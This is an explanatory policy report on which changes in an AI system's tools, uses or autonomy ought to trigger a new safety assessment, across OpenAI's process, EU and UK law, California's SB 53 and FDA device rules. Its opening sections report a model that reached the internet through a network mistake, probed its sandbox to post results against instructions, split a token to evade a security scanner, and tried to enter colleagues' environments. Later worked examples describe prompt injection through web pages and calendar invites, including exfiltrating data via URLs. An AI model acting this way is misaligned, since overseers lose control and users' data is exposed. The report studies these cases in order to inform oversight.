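In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a broader process with three stages. OpenAI first trains and tests a model in sandboxes, which are sealed computing environments, then lets its employees use the model for practical work, and finally releases it outside the company. The model needs a safety review before it moves to the next stage. At each stage, OpenAI considers whether its protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access. Because access is considered, a change in deployment can itself trigger a new assessment. Employees may give a model access to Slack, code and internal infrastructure, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a report from the Chinese technology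 news site IT之家, so the risk rises when employees start using the model, even if its weights stay the same.

These reviews happen only when a model moves between stages. If OpenAI adds a browser to a product a year after its public launch, the product has already passed both reviews, so OpenAI would need the clause on deployment conditions, or something like it, to catch the change.

A model may also gain access that nobody decided to give it, and a trigger that applies only to planned changes can't catch this. On September 20, a model in training exploited a mistake in OpenAI's network settings and got limited access to the internet. IT之家 reports that OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. OpenAI has since built a control system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of being ordered to.

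### Pausing a long-running model

Sometimes a developer discovers through use that an assessment was inadequate. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) discusses a model the company designed to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI gave some staff access and monitored the model's use. The model misbehaved in ways that the existing evaluations hadn't captured, so OpenAI paused access.

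In one case, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on Slack, but the contest's instructions were to submit them on GitHub. The model spent an hour looking for a weakness in its sandbox, found one and submitted its results publicly. Earlier models had given up on that part of the task. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen it, and several later records built on it.

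In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem it was supposed to solve. A security scanner blocked it after detecting an authentication token, a string of characters that works like a password. The model split the token in two, disguised the pieces and put them back together while its program ran, so that the scanner never detected the whole token. It told its user that it was doing this to get around the scanner.

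Many safeguards check one action at a time, and each action could look acceptable by itself. OpenAI concluded that an evaluation should resemble real use, including how long the runs last. So if testers watched an agent for an hour and customers will leave it running for a week, the old report probably isn't "reasonably applicable".

Before restoring access, OpenAI built new tests from the failures it had seen, added a monitor that follows the whole session and can pause it until the user has looked at what the model is doing, and made long sessions easier for users to inspect. It also changed the model itself. It had found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long runs, so it trained this one to remember them better. Any improvement after access returned could therefore have come from the new weights, the new safeguards or both.

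One of OpenAI's tests comes closer to measuring the safeguards alone. The company recreated a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved, this time with the new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, but OpenAI doesn't say how much more or whether it tested the original or the retrained model. The model may also behave differently each time, so an incident that didn't recur wouldn't prove much.

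OpenAI judged everything the safeguards missed to be low in severity. In one case, the model tried without good reason to get into other employees' computing environments, but failed. In another, it issued a command to end every process it had permission to stop in its working environment, but the command timed out. These attempts did no serious harm because they failed, but a model with broader permissions might have succeeded.

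OpenAI restored limited access and observed no serious attempt to get around the safeguards in the several weeks before it published its account. This is encouraging, but it covers only a limited group of OpenAI's own staff, working under a deliberately cautious monitor. The company has since been adjusting the monitor to interrupt people less often. Because this changes a safeguard, someone will have to check that the adjusted monitor still catches what the original did.

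## Which laws require a new assessment when the use changes?

OpenAI can rewrite its own Preparedness Framework, but it can't rewrite a law. The European Union's AI Act is the law closest to the FDA's device rule. Under the Act, a new purpose can make an existing AI system count as a new one that needs its own assessment, even if its weights haven't changed. Other laws have quite different triggers, such as a new function on a social network or the amount of computing used to retrain a model, so the same change can require an assessment under one law but not under another.

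### How the AI Act treats a new purpose

The Act's strictest rules apply to high-risk AI systems. These include safety components of products such as medical devices and lifts, and systems intended for sensitive purposes listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, credit scoring, education and law enforcement. The provider, usually the company that developed the system, must carry out a conformity assessment to show that it meets requirements on matters such as data, human oversight and accuracy. An organisation that uses the system is a deployer.

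Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines a system's intended purpose as the use its provider intends, including the specific context and conditions of use. The evidence of that intent is what the provider states in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. The FDA can also infer a device's intended use from its design and how it is distributed, so a provider in Europe may have more control over its system's intended purpose than a device maker has under FDA rules.

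Article 3 also defines a "substantial modification" as a change to a system already on the market or in service that the provider did not foresee or plan in its initial conformity assessment. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter the purpose for which the provider assessed it. After a substantial modification, Article 43 requires a new conformity assessment, even if the system stays with its current deployer.

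The two grounds are much like the FDA's, but the EU definition doesn't require the change of purpose to be "major". On a literal reading, even a modest change of purpose would count if the provider hadn't planned for it.

The Act is less clear about how certain a provider must be that a change affects compliance. Under Article 3, a change counts if compliance "is affected" as a result. Recital 128, in the Act's explanatory introduction, covers any change that "may affect" compliance, which is closer to the FDA's "could". Under the recital's wording, an engineer who isn't sure how a new tool will affect a system's accuracy would have to reassess it. Under Article 3, the engineer could argue that compliance hasn't been affected yet. Recitals help courts interpret a law but can't override its articles.

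For most Annex III purposes, Article 43 requires the provider to do the assessment itself, without an outside body. The FDA reviews any 510(k) that a device maker files, whereas the provider of a hiring tool generally decides whether its system needs a new assessment and then carries it out. National authorities can still investigate afterwards.

### A hiring tool with more to decide

*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) describes a retailer that buys a system for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The retailer's HR department then also uses it to evaluate existing employees for promotion, feeds it performance reviews and attendance records, and adds a feature that analyses applicants' videos. According to Schnurr, these changes would probably be a substantial modification if the original assessment did not anticipate them.

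Smaller changes are harder to classify. The retailer might start using the software for every job it advertises, including senior ones, or use the provider's settings menu to lower the score an applicant needs to be shortlisted. Either change could affect who gets hired, without any new code or training data. Schnurr thinks a move from one listed purpose to another can be assumed to be substantial, but finds the threshold ambiguous when a use expands within the same listed purpose. The FDA's chart would be more helpful here, because companies using it must compare a new group of patients with the old one.

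Since the initial assessment is the baseline, a provider can avoid later reassessments by making that assessment broad. If the provider of the hiring tool covers every kind of job from the start, using the tool to hire managers isn't an unforeseen change. This could be good for applicants, because the provider would have to consider management jobs before anyone used the tool to fill them. But a provider could list many uses and test few of them well. The FDA must agree to a device maker's predetermined change control plan, whereas most Annex III providers can decide for themselves which changes they have foreseen.

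The Act also explicitly exempts some performance changes in systems that continue to learn after they go on sale. These changes are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and documented them. A system that gradually adapts to a shop's new applicants might qualify, but if it started assessing promotions, its purpose would also have changed.

Schnurr's hospital example shows how an AI system can become less safe without being modified. One system estimates each patient's surgical risk. Another monitors patients on the ward and uses that estimate to decide how readily to raise an alarm. The first system's provider updates it under a plan declared in advance, and its estimates for elderly patients become more accurate. The ward system now receives estimates that follow a different pattern from those in its original tests, so it may miss patients who are getting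 worse. The update is probably not a substantial modification, and the ward system's provider has changed nothing.

A full reassessment needn't repeat every test. Schnurr cites the Commission's *Blue Guide* on product rules, under which a company doesn't have to redo tests on aspects of a product that the modification doesn't affect. The hospital would mainly need to check whether the ward system's alarms still worked with the new scores.

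Schnurr wants routine updates to stay outside the rule, partly because providers might otherwise avoid improving their systems. CERRE, the think tank that published the paper, received support or input for the series it belongs to from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, among others. Such companies would benefit from a high threshold, although CERRE says they are not responsible for the paper's contents.

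### When a customer changes the purpose

Under Article 25, a customer that changes a system's intended purpose so that the system becomes high-risk takes on the obligations of a provider. The article explicitly includes general-purpose AI systems, such as chat assistants. If a company uses one of these to build a tool that filters job applicants, it has to make sure the tool meets the high-risk requirements, even though the underlying model is unchanged.

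Under American device law, surgeons who used hernia mesh off-label for prolapse didn't take on a manufacturer's duties, but the AI Act can put such duties on whoever adopts a new use.

The law is much less clear when nobody formally adopts a new purpose. Schnurr imagines an employer that gives all its staff a general assistant. People in the HR department still rank candidates themselves, but some have the assistant summarise CVs or compare candidates' skills and degrees. If that is enough to change the purpose, many ordinary employers could become providers of high-risk systems. If it isn't, an assistant could considerably influence hiring without anyone having assessed it for that use. The Act also exempts systems that only do preparatory tasks and pose no significant risk. An employer could argue that a summary is preparatory, but a summary that leaves out a candidate's best qualification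 may decide the outcome before anyone reads the CV.

The original provider is no longer legally the provider of the repurposed system, but it must cooperate with the new provider. Under a 2026 amendment, this includes sharing known limitations and failure modes where relevant, and giving targeted access for testing. The duty to cooperate doesn't apply if the original provider clearly specified that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one. The new provider would then have to assess a system it didn't build, possibly without the original provider's help. According to Schnurr, the Act doesn't appear to require the new provider to tell the original provider about the new purpose.

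Excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service may not be enough to keep the developer's own product out of the high-risk category. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat high-risk uses as part of a system's intended purpose if the provider presents the system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude those uses. For example, an exclusion in the terms wouldn't help if the provider's advertisements showed a manager using the assistant to choose between applicants.

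This would partly solve the problem that a general chat model has hardly any stated purpose to depart from. A provider that wanted to avoid the high-risk rules would have to write down concrete limits, and anyone could see when a customer exceeded them. But the draft is not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can authoritatively interpret the Act.

A rule about changed purposes fits agents even less well. Suppose a manager tells an office agent to fill a vacancy in the accounts department, and the agent decides by itself to score the applicants. The employer never chose to use AI for recruitment, and the developer may have added only planning and tool use. Schnurr concludes that Article 25 is poorly suited to systems whose purpose emerges from their behaviour, and wants the Commission to clarify who would be responsible.

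### The postponed dates

These high-risk duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the Act, entered into force on July 27, 2026 and postponed them. According to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), they will apply from December 2, 2027 to systems for Annex III purposes, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices and toys. These dates are fixed, so companies can't count on a further delay if technical standards are late. The Omnibus also amended Article 43, but National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* describes the Act's core requirements as unchanged.

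Systems already in use before the relevant date come under the high-risk rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception, and the Commission's draft gives August 2, 2030 as their deadline to comply.

The Act's transitional rule refers only to a system's design, while the FDA's rule for devices on sale before May 1976 covers both design and use. If a retailer bought a hiring tool in early 2027 and started using it for promotions in 2029 without altering the software, it could argue that the system is still exempt. A regulator could reply that, under Recital 128, a high-risk system with a new purpose is a new system, so the old system's date doesn't matter. Either way, the retailer would have a reason to keep the old tool, because a replacement would clearly fall under the Act.

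### A trigger based on training compute

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chat assistants. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 set out when a company that modifies someone else's model becomes responsible for a new one. According to Schnurr, the test is whether the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk changes significantly. To make this easier to apply, the guidelines set a threshold for the amount of computing used in the modification. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a law firm's analysis, gives the threshold as one third of the computing used to train the original model.

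If a developer used 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model, a customer would have to use more than 10²⁵ to pass the threshold. That much computing is expensive, so few customers would pass it by accident. The test is easy to apply because a company can count operations without judging whether a purpose is new.

A company that connects the model to a browser, an inbox and a payment system does no training, so its modification counts as zero, even if the company also removes every human check and gives the system to a million children. A small amount of fine-tuning could remove a model's refusals and still fall far below the one-third threshold.

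The compute test makes more sense for deciding who is responsible for a model than for measuring risk. A company that exceeds the compute threshold takes on a model provider's duties, such as preparing technical documentation. A company below the threshold may still be the provider of a high-risk system if it uses the model for hiring. A modified system may need a new safety test even if the modification used little compute.

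### Tools and integrations in the Code of Practice

The original developer has broader duties if its model poses "systemic risk", the Act's term for risk that comes from the most advanced general-purpose models and could spread widely. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* explains how to meet these duties. Its Safety and Security chapter covers four risks in particular: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Providers don't have to follow the Code. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) says they can demonstrate compliance in other ways and the Commission could begin enforcing the underlying rules on August 2, 2026.

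The Code has two levels of reassessment. Signatories run "lighter-touch" evaluations, which may be automated, at trigger points throughout a model's life. They choose these points themselves, based on factors such as time, training compute, stage of development, user access, inference compute (computing used when the model runs) and affordances. A developer could, for example, schedule a quick test for when a model first gets internet access or reaches ten million users. The developer must describe and justify its trigger points. This is a firmer commitment than OpenAI's statement that it "may from time to time" run such tests.

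A full reassessment is necessary if the developer has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification for accepting a model's risks has been "materially undermined". The developer then also has to update its Model Report, the document in which it explains to the EU's AI Office why the risks are acceptable. The Code gives five examples of such grounds:

- a condition that the developer listed in advance as one that would invalidate its justification has occurred;
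- the model's "capabilities, propensities, and/or affordances" have changed or will change materially, for example through further training, "access to additional tools" or more inference compute;
- the model's "use and/or integrations into AI systems" have changed or will change materially;
- a serious incident or near miss has involved the model or a similar one;
- new developments suggest that the old assessment is materially inaccurate, for instance because testing methods have improved.

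Only the further training in the second example necessarily produces new weights. The Code is therefore much closer to a deployment trigger than the compute test is, although both concern the same family of models.

The Code's glossary doesn't define "affordances", but an appendix puts them in a single list with other sources of systemic risk. The list includes access to tools, the level of human oversight, the number of users, how the developer releases the model and how vulnerable the affected environment is. It could therefore cover a change that leaves a system's tools the same, such as letting an agent work without approval or expanding a chatbot from a thousand users to a hundred million.

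The timing of the reassessment depends on how the change came about. A developer that deliberately changes a model must complete the full assessment and the updated report before making the change available on the market. In other cases, it has a "reasonable amount of time" after becoming aware of the problem. The stricter timing probably also applies to adding a tool such as a browser. A developer might argue that this changes the product and not the model, but under the glossary, versions with different tools or safeguards are versions of the model. If customers start using the existing version for something more dangerous, the developer will be assessing a use that is already under way.

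Developers also have to update the reports on their most capable models every six months. They can skip an update if the model's "capabilities, propensities, and/or affordances have not changed" since the last one. OpenAI's version of this exemption mentions only capabilities, but under the Code, new access to email or a cloud computer would count as a changed affordance. Because of the "and/or", someone could argue that a developer can skip the update if any one of the three is unchanged. But signatories are supposed to interpret the Code in light of its aim of assessing and reducing systemic risk, and that reading would defeat the aim.

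The Code also covers more research than the high-risk rules do. Schnurr explains that the AI Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a system goes on the market, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions. The Code's lighter tests also apply during development, so they could cover research runs like the one that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

The Code is weak as a deployment trigger mainly because every ground depends on the developer's earlier justification. If a report has already considered a model with every tool, adding one of them may not undermine that justification. This is sensible if the tests were thorough, and it saves the developer from repeating work. But a vague justification is hard to undermine, as with OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Also, a browser agent that leaks a customer's files would rarely amount to a systemic risk, however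 many customers were affected this way.

### New functions on a social network

Article 34 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess systemic risks, such as the spread of illegal content. They must do this at least once a year, and also before they deploy functions likely to have a "critical impact" on those risks. The trigger for a new assessment doesn't depend on a model or a stated purpose.

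X's experience with Grok, xAI's chatbot, shows how this can apply to AI. In late December 2025, people began asking Grok on X to turn photographs of real women and children into sexualised images. In mid-January, X said it had blocked Grok's account from editing pictures to show real people in revealing clothing.

On January 26, 2026, the European Commission opened formal proceedings against X, partly to examine whether X had assessed the risks of Grok's functions and sent the Commission a report before deploying those functions on the platform. Grok's images were public and widely documented, but the missing assessment was an allegation, and opening proceedings does not establish that a company broke the law.

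The trigger in Article 34 suits this kind of case because it applies whether or not xAI had retrained its model. An image editor in a private app produces a picture for one person, but on X the same editor could take a stranger's photograph from a public post and publish the edited version in a reply to her, where thousands of people might see it.

The UK's Online Safety Act has a lower threshold. Under section 9, a service on which users share content must carry out a further assessment of illegal content before making any "significant change" to its design or operation. The change doesn't need to have a critical impact, and the duty isn't limited to the largest platforms. The regulator, Ofcom, opened its own investigation into X on January 12, 2026, which also covered whether X had updated its risk assessment before making significant changes. Here too, opening an investigation didn't mean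 that the regulator had found a breach.

Both laws require the assessment before the change, but they mainly cover what people share or encounter on a service. Section 9, as Parliament passed it in 2023, might not apply to a chatbot that only answers one user at a time. The office worker's email assistant would probably fall outside both duties.

National Law Review reports that the EU's Omnibus has since added AI that generates non-consensual intimate imagery or child sexual abuse material to the AI Act's list of prohibited practices. Because the harm is so clear, lawmakers chose to ban these systems rather than require another assessment.

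### California's frontier law and rules for governments

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, regulates developers of the most advanced models. Its main trigger is the deployment of a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. The developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys the model, and large developers must include summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk.

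The law mostly lets large developers decide what "substantially modified" means, though each must explain in its published framework how it decides. A developer could count new tools and greater autonomy, or only changes to the weights. The main trigger doesn't mention new users, longer runs or a different purpose, though the law separately requires large developers to report regularly to the state on catastrophic risks from using models internally.

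Rules for governments' own use of AI can be more direct, because the agency that writes the rule often controls the deployment. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires federal departments to complete an algorithmic impact assessment before they put an automated decision system into production, and to review and update the assessment when the system's functionality or scope changes. Extending a system from sorting applications for one benefit to sorting them for another changes its scope, even if the model stays the same.

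The US Office of Management and Budget's memorandum M-25-21 (2025) requires federal agencies to monitor AI that significantly affects people's rights or safety. The monitoring must be able to detect changes in both the system and its context of use. This duty is weaker than Canada's because an agency could notice a new context without having to do a new assessment first.

### An unchanged model gains control of a computer

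Suppose a developer sells a chat assistant based on one of the most advanced models, then lets the assistant open files, fill in forms and click buttons on a user's computer. The model's weights stay the same. Assume that the high-risk rules are in force and that the developer has signed the Code of Practice.

| Rule | Who might have to act | Is computer control enough to require an assessment? |
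|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk rules | The provider of a high-risk system that uses the model | Yes, if the change was unforeseen and affects compliance or the intended purpose |
| Code of Practice | The developer | Yes, if it materially undermines the case for accepting the model's systemic risks |
| Digital Services Act | A very large platform that adds the feature | Yes, if a critical impact on its systemic risks is likely |
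| California's SB 53 | The developer | Only if the result counts as a "substantially modified version" |

A bank might build a credit-scoring system on the assistant and assess it for that purpose. At first, a loan officer reads each score and enters the decision herself. If the assistant then gains computer control, it can enter the decision for her. The purpose is still credit scoring, but the human oversight that the bank described in its assessment may be gone. Schnurr's examples of changes that may affect compliance include tools that let a system operate more autonomously, so the bank would probably need a new assessment. A florist that uses the same assistant to reply to customers would not need one, because replying to customers isn't a high-risk purpose.

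The developer's duty under the Code doesn't depend on the bank or the florist. The developer would have to consider whether the ability to operate computers makes the model more useful for a cyberattack or harder to control. If its last report covered only the model's use in a chat window, it would very likely have to finish a new assessment before release. If it had already tested the model with full computer control and similar safeguards, it might need to do little more than check that the safeguards work in the new product.

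The Digital Services Act wouldn't apply to the developer just for selling the assistant. It could apply to a social network that let the assistant run its members' accounts, since one person could then post and reply through hundreds of accounts at once. The network would have to assess that risk before launching the feature, even if the developer had already assessed the model.

Under SB 53, whether a new assessment is required would depend on the developer's own framework. If the developer defined a substantial modification by changes in capability, and measured capability under ideal conditions, it could conclude that the model had always been able to operate a computer and so had not been modified.

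## How could a workable trigger be written, and who would apply it?

Under California's SB 53, a developer can define a substantial modification to exclude giving a model control of a computer. It would have less room to do so if the trigger depended on facts an engineer can check, such as whether an assistant can now send email. Much of the FDA's Flowchart A works this way. One question is whether a device will be sold over the counter, and nobody has to decide whether that is "significant" to answer it.

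### Six questions to ask before a change

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written for an imaginary AI developer, adapts the two levels of testing in the EU's Code of Practice. The developer runs lighter tests at certain points during development, such as before giving a model new tools or letting new teams use it. A material change in the model's capabilities, propensities, configurations or affordances calls for a full assessment. METR doesn't present the draft as an ideal framework, and an engineer using it would still have to decide which changes are material.

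The six questions below could help her decide. These illustrative questions borrow from the FDA's chart and are not an official test. For each one, she compares the changed system with the version her company last assessed in full.

1. Does the change give the system a new way to act, or make it much better at using the ones it has?
2. Will the system read text from a source that outsiders can write to and that the last assessment didn't cover?
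3. Does the change remove or weaken a human check or another safeguard?
4. Will the system run for longer without anyone looking at what it does?
5. Will it reach people who are less able to notice its mistakes or recover from them, or will people rely on it for more serious decisions?
6. Together with the features the system already has, could the change make possible a harm that the last assessment ruled out or didn't consider?

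As under the FDA's rule, a possible effect is enough, so an engineer who isn't sure should answer yes. The answers lead to one of three outcomes:

- If every answer is no, the company records its reasons and goes ahead.
- If any answer to questions 1 to 5 is yes, it runs targeted tests first.
- If the answer to question 6 is yes, it reassesses the whole system.

A single yes can end the process on the FDA's chart, but here the company has to answer all six questions because the answers determine what it tests. If the system will read web pages, testers should plant instructions in web pages. If it will run all night, they should test it for that long. If teenagers will use it, the company needs to test it with teenagers under supervision, because simulated users were a poor substitute for real ones in the Oxford study of medical advice.

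The company should reconsider its answers if a test result is surprising. The FDA similarly advises device makers that have decided not to file to revisit that decision if their routine tests produce unexpected results.

Changes that only remove access, such as disconnecting a tool after an attack, can usually go ahead at once with a note in the file. The company should still answer the question about better performance, since agents sometimes succeed more often after losing most of their tools.

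### An email assistant gains three features

Suppose a company has fully assessed an assistant that reads its user's inbox and drafts replies, which she checks and sends herself. The company then gives the assistant a read-only connection to her calendar so it can see when she is free. Next it lets the assistant read web pages, but only copies that a search company has already stored. Finally, it lets the assistant send replies without her approval. The table compares each new version with the original.

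| Question | Read-only calendar | Calendar and stored web pages | All that, plus sending without approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| New or much better ways to act? | No | No | Yes |
| New text from outsiders? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Weaker checks? | No | No | Yes |
| Longer unsupervised runs? | No | No | Yes |
| Less protected users or more serious decisions? | No | No | No |
| New harm in combination? | No | No | Yes |
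| Outcome | Record the decision | Run targeted tests | Reassess in full |

The calendar needs only a few lines in the file because the assistant sees only free and busy times. If it could read the text of invitations, a stranger could send one with instructions in the description. The company would have to test the assistant with invitations containing such instructions before launch.

Testers would check whether instructions planted in the web pages change the drafts in ways the user is likely to miss, such as a new bank account number at the bottom of an invoice. She still reads every reply, and the assistant still cannot contact anyone itself.

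An ordinary browser would be more dangerous, because opening a web page can also send data out, though few people think of it that way. A planted instruction could get the assistant to open a page on the attacker's site and include a client's bank details in the web address, where the attacker could read them. The user wouldn't see this, because she checks only the drafts. The assistant already reads private messages and strangers' text, so the browser would give it all three properties in Meta's Rule of Two, and the company would have to reassess it in full.

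Sending messages without approval changes far more of the answers than either earlier feature. The full reassessment would cover planted instructions, mistakes such as a wrong price, and long overnight runs. It could reuse any web test results that still apply. It might lead to permission to message only colleagues at first, or to a ten-minute delay so the user can stop a message.

### Small changes add up

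Suppose the company lets the assistant work unsupervised for one hour, then raises the limit by 25 per cent every month. Its rule is that any increase of more than 50 per cent needs testing. If it compares each version with the previous one, the rule will never trigger a test, although after a year the assistant will be allowed to work unsupervised for more than 14 hours at a time. If it compares each version with the one it last assessed, the rule will trigger a test in the second month, when the limit reaches about 94 minutes.

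The FDA wants device manufacturers to make the second comparison. When a manufacturer makes several changes at once, it should also consider each one separately and then all of them together. A seemingly single change may also turn out to be several. The FDA's software guidance gives the example of a new operating system, which may have unintended effects on other parts of a device's software. Similarly, a company that replaces an assistant's harness may change what the assistant remembers, which tools it uses and how fast it works.

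The baseline should move only after a full reassessment. If a company reset it after every round of targeted tests, it could pass ten narrow tests in a row without anyone looking at the ten features together. When a device maker must file a new 510(k), the FDA wants it to describe earlier changes that the maker only recorded, if they are of a kind that the original 510(k) would have covered. Reviewers can then see how much the device has changed overall. Meanwhile, the maker can make smaller changes immediately if they don't depend on the one under review. The email company could likewise launch the calendar while it was assessing whether to let the assistant send email.

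None of this works if the original assessment is vague. A useful one would list the assistant's tools, the sources it reads, the actions it can take, the checks on those actions, its longest run, who its users are and how many users the assessment covers. The six questions don't cover growth, so the company needs to set a number of users, such as 100,000, at which it will look for harms that were too rare to matter before.

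### Approving changes in advance

Since December 2022, American law has explicitly let the FDA approve some changes to a device before the manufacturer makes them. The manufacturer describes the changes in a predetermined change control plan and submits it with its application for the device. If the FDA authorises both, the manufacturer can make those changes without filing again. The current guidance for devices that use AI is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), which follows an earlier final version from December 2024.

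In that earlier version, the FDA (2024) recommends that a plan have three parts. The first describes each change the manufacturer intends to make. The second sets out how the manufacturer will develop and test the change, including the results the device must achieve. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, individually and in combination. The plan should also specify whether the software will update itself or a person will update it, and whether every hospital will get the same update.

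In the webinar *Final Guidance* (2025), FDA staff described a hypothetical imaging system that highlights possible cancers while a doctor examines a patient who has received an imaging drug. The manufacturer's plan for future changes let it retrain the software to find lesions faster, provided that accuracy stayed above a set level. The retrained version processed images 20 per cent faster and was just as accurate, so the manufacturer didn't need to make a new submission. Later the manufacturer wanted to use the system with a different dosing schedule for the drug. It had to make a new submission for this change because the plan didn't mention it and it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

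A new use will mostly fall outside such a plan. All the changes must stay within the device's intended use, and the FDA thinks they should generally stay within its indications for use too, because most new indications would be difficult to assess in advance. Jessica Paulsen, an FDA official quoted by RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, said some companies "shoot for the moon and go a little too big". But a plan might let a manufacturer add another compatible device, or name a subgroup of the original patients after retraining the software on more data from that subgroup. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) notes that the August 2025 version also explains when a change still needs a new submission.

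The FDA's plans are therefore best suited to putting a new model into an existing use. A company that adds tools to a fixed model has nearly the opposite problem, and only the exception for compatible devices comes close to addressing it. There is also little experience to learn from. Carvalho and colleagues (2025) found that 15 of the 1,016 AI-enabled devices the FDA had authorised by the end of 2024 had a plan. The plans are optional, and the first final guidance on them for AI came out only in December 2024.

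The basic idea could still be useful for deployment changes. Kovrr, a software vendor, suggests that companies use it to manage changes to AI in general. Kovrr argues that if every change requires full revalidation, teams start to avoid updating their models. A vendor's blog is weak evidence for this, but the risk is plausible.

For the email assistant, a plan might allow unapproved replies to existing clients, once the assistant has shown that it can write to colleagues safely. It would have to specify:

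- the exact change, such as up to 20 replies a day for each user, with no attachments;
- the tests and the results that count as a pass;
- the other planned features that the tests must include, so that nobody approves a combination by accident;
- who can switch the feature off, and how quickly;
- the events that cancel the plan, such as a serious incident or a new kind of attack.

The pass mark needs particular care because it determines how much testing is needed. Suppose the company wants to be 95 per cent confident that fewer than one planted instruction in 1,000 succeeds. Its testers will need about 3,000 attempts, even if none succeeds. If the plan promised only "thorough testing", the company could stop after 50.

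The FDA ties each plan to the version of the device it authorised. An AI plan should likewise lapse when the company replaces the model, since Astra and Sol behaved very differently in the same simulation. The plan should not cover new groups of users, because a company can test a new tool in advance but can't know how ten-year-olds will use a product until some have tried it.

A device maker that departs from its plan risks having its products seized, but a company that writes a plan for itself can change it the day before a launch unless someone outside the launch team has the power to refuse.

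### Objections to a fixed list

A new use can be hard to identify for a general chat model because the model has hardly any stated purpose to compare it with. The six questions mostly avoid this problem by comparing the system with its last assessment instead. Even a developer that sets no limits on what its assistant is for has tested it with particular tools, on runs of a certain length and with certain kinds of users.

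The comparison helps much less when only the purpose changes, as when people began asking ChatGPT for medical advice. To catch such a change, a company has to watch how people use its product and decide in advance what will count as a new use. It might go through the questions whenever a sensitive topic reaches 1 per cent of conversations. But a use can be dangerous long before it is common, so the objection is still partly right.

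Reviewers may also have too much to do if a company launches something every day, depending on how many changes need more than a record. Suppose a company makes 200 changes a year. It only records 170 of them, which takes half an hour each. It tests another 25 for three working days each and fully reassesses the other 5 for 30 working days each. With eight-hour days, that comes to 1,885 hours, or about one person's work for a year. Fully reassessing all 200 would take 48,000 hours.

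These figures are invented. A company that mainly builds agents would have a harder time. If 50 of its 200 changes needed a full reassessment, those alone would take 12,000 hours. It could reduce the work by assessing several planned features together, which would also better test how they interact. If it still couldn't keep up, it would have to launch fewer features that give agents new powers, or accept launching some of them without knowing whether they were safe.

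Some developers might prefer to launch first, monitor everything and fix problems as they appear, which can be the better method when mistakes are small and reversible. If the assistant suggests an awkward meeting time, for example, users will soon complain and nobody will be much worse off.

Monitoring can replace a trigger only when the company can notice a problem and withdraw the feature before much harm is done, so it is a poor substitute when the damage is hard to undo. Suppose the assistant leaks one client's file in every 10,000 emails, sends 50,000 emails a day, and the company takes three days to notice. By then it will have leaked about 15 files, and switching the feature off won't undo those leaks. *Deployment corrections* (2023) describes ways to respond when a model turns out to be dangerous after release, and treats them as contingency plans for when earlier risk management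 falls short. It recommends that developers keep control over access to their models so that they can respond.

### Tools that the model's developer never sees

A company can't reassess a combination of tools that it doesn't know about. An outside programmer may build a connection between an assistant and a payment service, an employer may install it, and an employee may then give it access to her files. The model's developer might have no part in any of these decisions.

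Doctors' off-label use of devices is similar, because the manufacturer doesn't control it and may not know about it. But a surgeon has years of training, examines the patient and may have to answer for a bad result. An employee who clicks "allow" usually has no special knowledge of prompt injection, and she puts at risk every client whose letters are in her inbox. The case for leaving the decision to her seems much weaker than the case for leaving it to surgeons, and the history of surgical mesh gives reason to doubt even that.

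Device law also has a category that suits this problem better, the remanufacturer. The FDA's 2017 guidance quotes a regulation that defines a remanufacturer as anyone who does something to a finished device that significantly changes its performance, safety specifications or intended use. The definition depends on what people do to the device, so it can include someone who had no part in making it. The EU's AI Act takes a similar approach to customers who change a system's purpose to a high-risk one.

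For AI, this suggests giving each duty to whoever controls the relevant decision. The following division is an illustration.

Only the developer can test a model thoroughly before anyone builds on it. The developer should test the model with common kinds of tools, then publish which tools it used, how long the runs lasted and where the model failed. It should also warn its customers before changing the weights or the built-in safeguards, since their own assessments depend on both.

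Whoever builds a tool should state what it can read, what it can change and where it can send data. An employer could then see when a single connection gives an assistant both access to private files and a way to send them out.

The deployer, here the employer, chooses the combination and decides which actions need approval, so it should answer the six questions and keep the record. This is reasonable for a bank but much less so for a florist with three employees. For small businesses, the company that runs the platform could handle most of this by offering combinations it has already assessed and blocking the rest until someone qualified has reviewed them.

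The user should only have to make decisions she can understand. When she connects a new tool, the software can check for dangerous combinations and either block the connection or require her approval for each message that leaves the system. But if she builds her own agent from a model with public weights, she is also the deployer, and probably nobody will check her work.

### Who decides, and what a wrong decision costs

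Reassessing too often wastes money and delays useful features, while reassessing too rarely lets harmful ones through. Suppose a new feature has probability p of a serious problem, which would cost $10 million. Targeted tests cost $10,000 and find half of such problems, while a full reassessment costs $200,000 and finds 80 per cent. The company fixes whatever it finds.

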